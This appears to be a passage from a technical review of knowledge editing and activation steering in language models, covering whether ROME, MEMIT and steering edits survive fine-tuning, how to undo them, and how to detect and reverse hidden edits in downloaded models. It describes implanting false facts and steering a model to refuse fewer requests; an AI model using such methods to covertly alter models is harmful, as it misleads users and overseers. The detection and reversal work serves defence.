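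Cheng and colleagues conclude that training all the weights removes the most edits. This holds on average, but on GPT-J it removed almost none, while LoRA removed a noticeable share. AlphaEdit's edits were more fragile than MEMIT's on Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL, possibly because AlphaEdit writes in directions that the model rarely uses for ordinary text, so later training can change them without making the new task harder to learn.

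Cheng and colleagues also counted how many successful edits later failed, but these counts are inconsistent with their success rates. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT on GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning reportedly reversed 22.4% of the successful edits, yet the success rate (efficacy) fell only from 99.1% to 94.3%. Failed edits that later began to work can't explain the gap, because fewer than 1% of edits had failed before fine-tuning. The efficacy scores are probably more reliable.

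### Which layers to leave alone

Wen and Zhang found that edits survived further training more often when the edited layer was frozen. When they trained only the layers of GPT-2 XL after layer 40, edits made in an early layer by ROME or fine-tuning survived as often as unedited facts. They also edited layer 10 and then trained only five consecutive layers at a time. The edits survived least often when those five layers were centred on layer 10.

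Cheng and colleagues tested 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2. Efficacy was 57.8% after they trained only the edited layers, 60.3% after they trained only the other layers, and 90.6% after they trained all layers. With 100 edits, the figures were 66%, 72% and 98%.

The figures for training all layers may be a mistake. They are identical to the paper's main results for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, but its main results for Llama 2 with DoRA are 56.9% for 1,000 edits and 61% for 100. If the Llama 2 figures are the correct ones, training all layers removed slightly more edits than training only some.

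This would still leave a disagreement about whether freezing the edited layers is enough. The layers before the edit may explain it, because they compute the key that retrieves the new value. If later training changes the Eiffel Tower's key from $k_*$ to $k_* + \delta$, the edited matrix returns

$$W'(k_* + \delta) = v_* + W'\delta$$

which may no longer lead to "Rome". By training only layers after layer 40, Wen and Zhang left both the key and the edited matrix unchanged. Cheng and colleagues' test on the other layers presumably included some before the edit.

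Freezing layers makes later training slower and less effective, so it is better to fine-tune before editing when possible. Cheng and colleagues also found that editing first lowered scores on the later task by an average of 6% with LoRA and 15% when they trained all the weights, although results varied widely.

Neither study tested synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Wen and Zhang think a model's original knowledge lasts because the model learned it from many different texts. If they are right, facts implanted by SDF should last longer than ROME's edits.

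### Steering a model after retraining

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* tested steering stored in the weights. The researchers amplified a direction for short answers in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which shortened the average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. They then trained all the weights, either on example answers or by reinforcement learning with a reward model.

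After training on example answers, the average length was 68.6 tokens, so the models kept 73% of the effect. The three Llama models kept all of it, but SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original length. After reinforcement learning, the average was 59.4 tokens. Unsteered models averaged 95.9 tokens after the same reinforcement learning, so that training can't have produced most of the brevity by itself. A second steered behaviour, refusing fewer requests, faded much more when the training examples included refusals.

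Later training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit's change to the weights in any run, even when the original behaviour returned. Finding the edit still in the weights is therefore poor evidence that it still works.

The researchers didn't test whether a vector extracted before training still works afterwards. They suspect that the old vector could fail where a behaviour has returned, because the model may now produce that behaviour through different directions.

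*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested whether vectors trained to improve mathematics transfer between models of the same family, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Vectors from fine-tuned models gave base models between 28% and 74% of the improvement that the base models got from their own vectors. The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely preserves these directions, but the low end of that range is weak support for the claim. Transfer from the base model to the fine-tuned one is more relevant to whether an edit survives fine-tuning.

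Recomputing the vector after training is the safest approach, and takes fairly little compute for a difference of means. SAKE's map would probably also need refitting, because it was fitted to the old model's activations. SAKE's scope detector should keep working, since it uses a separate model to compare texts.

### Undoing an edit

Turning off steering restores the original model exactly. An engineer can undo a weight edit exactly by restoring a saved copy of the original matrix, or nearly exactly by saving the change and subtracting it later. Storing the change from one ROME edit to Llama 2 7B takes about 15,000 numbers.

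Subtraction is less clean if other edits came later. Suppose ROME makes the change $\Delta_1$, then makes a second edit so that the key $k_2$ returns $v_2$. After the engineer subtracts $\Delta_1$, that key returns

$$v_2 - \Delta_1 k_2$$

The error is small if the two subjects have very different keys. If someone has fine-tuned the model since the edit, subtraction also leaves weights that adapted to the edited matrix, so the result differs from the model that the same training would have produced without the edit.

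Another option is to write the old fact back with a new edit. If ROME uses the same key and finds the value $v_{back}$ for "Paris", the matrix becomes

$$W'' = W + (v_{back} - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*}$$

The edit towards "Rome" has cancelled out, but the new matrix equals the original $W$ only if $v_{back}$ equals $Wk_*$, the layer's original output. ROME searches for any value that makes "Paris" very likely, so it will probably find a different one. Part of that difference is then added to the layer's output for other subjects with similar keys.

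Writing a fact back can also make the model too confident. In Wen and Zhang's tests of ROME, the model gave the new objects an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for facts it already knew. Fine-tuning can't be cancelled this way, and a second round of training can do further damage.

### Reversing an edit without the original weights

Someone who downloads an edited model may have no copy of the original and no idea what changed. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, developed a method to remove such edits. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size:

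$$W' = \sigma_1u_1v_1^T + \sigma_2u_2v_2^T + \dots$$

A ROME edit adds a large rank-one change, so the first few pieces may contain most of it. The method deletes those pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the rows of the largest piece had a cosine similarity of up to 0.98 with the rows of the edit, but in Llama 3 8B the figure was only 0.20.

Youssef and colleagues tried this on 310 ROME edits, each made separately. They counted the original answer as restored if the model's next token matched the unedited model's. The table gives percentages.

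| Model | Original answer restored, 1 piece deleted | Original answer restored, 15 deleted | New object remains, 15 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 93.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 78.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9 | 62.6 | 24.5 |

The method often removes the new object without restoring the old answer. In Qwen2.5 it sometimes fails to remove the new object at all, and after one attempted reversal the model still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. The deletions didn't lower Llama 3's scores on six general tests, but Youssef and colleagues compared those scores with the edited model's, not the original's. They report that the method also works on batches and sequences of edits.

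Deleting pieces can also help detect an edit. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model wrote for the same text. GPT-J averaged 1.37 with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited ones. The averages for Llama 3 were closer, at 1.36 and 1.84. A test based on this count needs a threshold, which some unedited models may exceed.

They also built EditScope, which identifies the new object from the edited matrix alone. They trained one layer's remaining weights on 600 edited matrices to make the model output each edit's new object when given five meaningless tokens. EditScope then identified 91% to 99% of the new objects in unseen ROME edits, and 87% to nearly 100% for relations missing from its training set.

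This method is less useful when the original model is unavailable, because its training matrices were made by editing that model. Anyone who has the original can compare its weights directly with the suspect ones. Reversal by deleting pieces doesn't require the original model.

### What one fact costs

| Method | Preparing one fact | Extra work per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | One sentence | A few more tokens |
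| ROME | A few seconds of optimisation, plus key statistics once per layer | None |
| SAKE | 10 to 20 seconds of text generation and about 200 forward passes | Scope detector and, when it accepts, the map |
| SDF | Tens of thousands of documents and a training run | None |

A forward pass is one run of the model on a text. At 15 tokens per text, SAKE's 200 passes would cover 3,000 tokens, while the documents in one SDF run contain roughly 20 million. Training on a token also takes more computation than running a forward pass on it.

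Most of the preparation for ROME is calculating the key statistics. For Llama 2 7B, the matrix $C$ has about 121 million entries per layer. Fine-tuning the model may change the keys, so the statistics may need recalculating.

For steering, storage can matter more than preparation. SAKE's map for Llama 2 7B has a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or nearly 17 million. Stored in full, the maps for 1,000 facts would contain more than twice as many numbers as the model. Since each map comes from only about 100 texts, an engineer could probably compress it heavily.

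Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models seldom give. Even with an open model, steering can conflict with software designed to run models quickly. Such software often merges several operations into one, but steering has to change the calculation at a particular layer. The software also often processes many users' prompts together, but steering may have to apply to only one of them. ROME and SDF avoid this problem because their edited models run as ordinary models.

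### Rating methods on eight criteria

Ostermann and colleagues compare methods of adapting a model on eight criteria. They give a plus for a commonly demonstrated strength, a minus for a known limitation or cost, and a zero for mixed or limited evidence. The table shows their ratings for three methods and the basis for the steering ratings. Here "steering" means vectors computed from differences between activations.

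| Criterion | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering | Basis of the steering rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | + | + | + | Tests on data like that used to build the vector |
| Generalisation | + | + | 0 | Mixed test results on unfamiliar prompts |
| Specificity | − | 0 | + | Small measured losses on MMLU |
| Compute efficiency | − | + | + | Number of forward passes and added running cost |
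| Data efficiency | − | 0 | + | Tests with different numbers of examples |
| Composability | − | + | 0 | A few tests of combined vectors |
| Usability | − | − | 0 | Mostly judgement |
| Reversibility | − | + | + | How the method works |

Ostermann and colleagues ran no new experiments and call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive". Most of the ratings draw on measurements from other papers, which used different models and tasks. The usability ratings depend most on the researchers' own judgement, and they say the evidence for steering is too limited for a structured evaluation.

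They also say that researchers rarely measure reversibility, because the method usually determines whether an edit can be undone. They give full fine-tuning a minus on the assumption that undoing it requires retraining the base model. A developer who kept the original weights can load them again, so the minus applies only to someone who has just the fine-tuned model.

Composability, or whether several changes work together without interfering, is also rarely measured directly. They cite a study by Ilharco and colleagues as support for combining steering vectors, but that study adds differences between models' weights, not steering vectors. They give LoRA a plus for composability even though they also say that combining several LoRA modules cleanly remains difficult.

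The plus for steering's reliability is also debatable. Ostermann and colleagues define reliability partly as stable behaviour when the input varies, but Braun and colleagues found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of questions. The comparison includes no locate-and-edit method, so it doesn't show how steering compares with ROME or MEMIT on any of the eight criteria.
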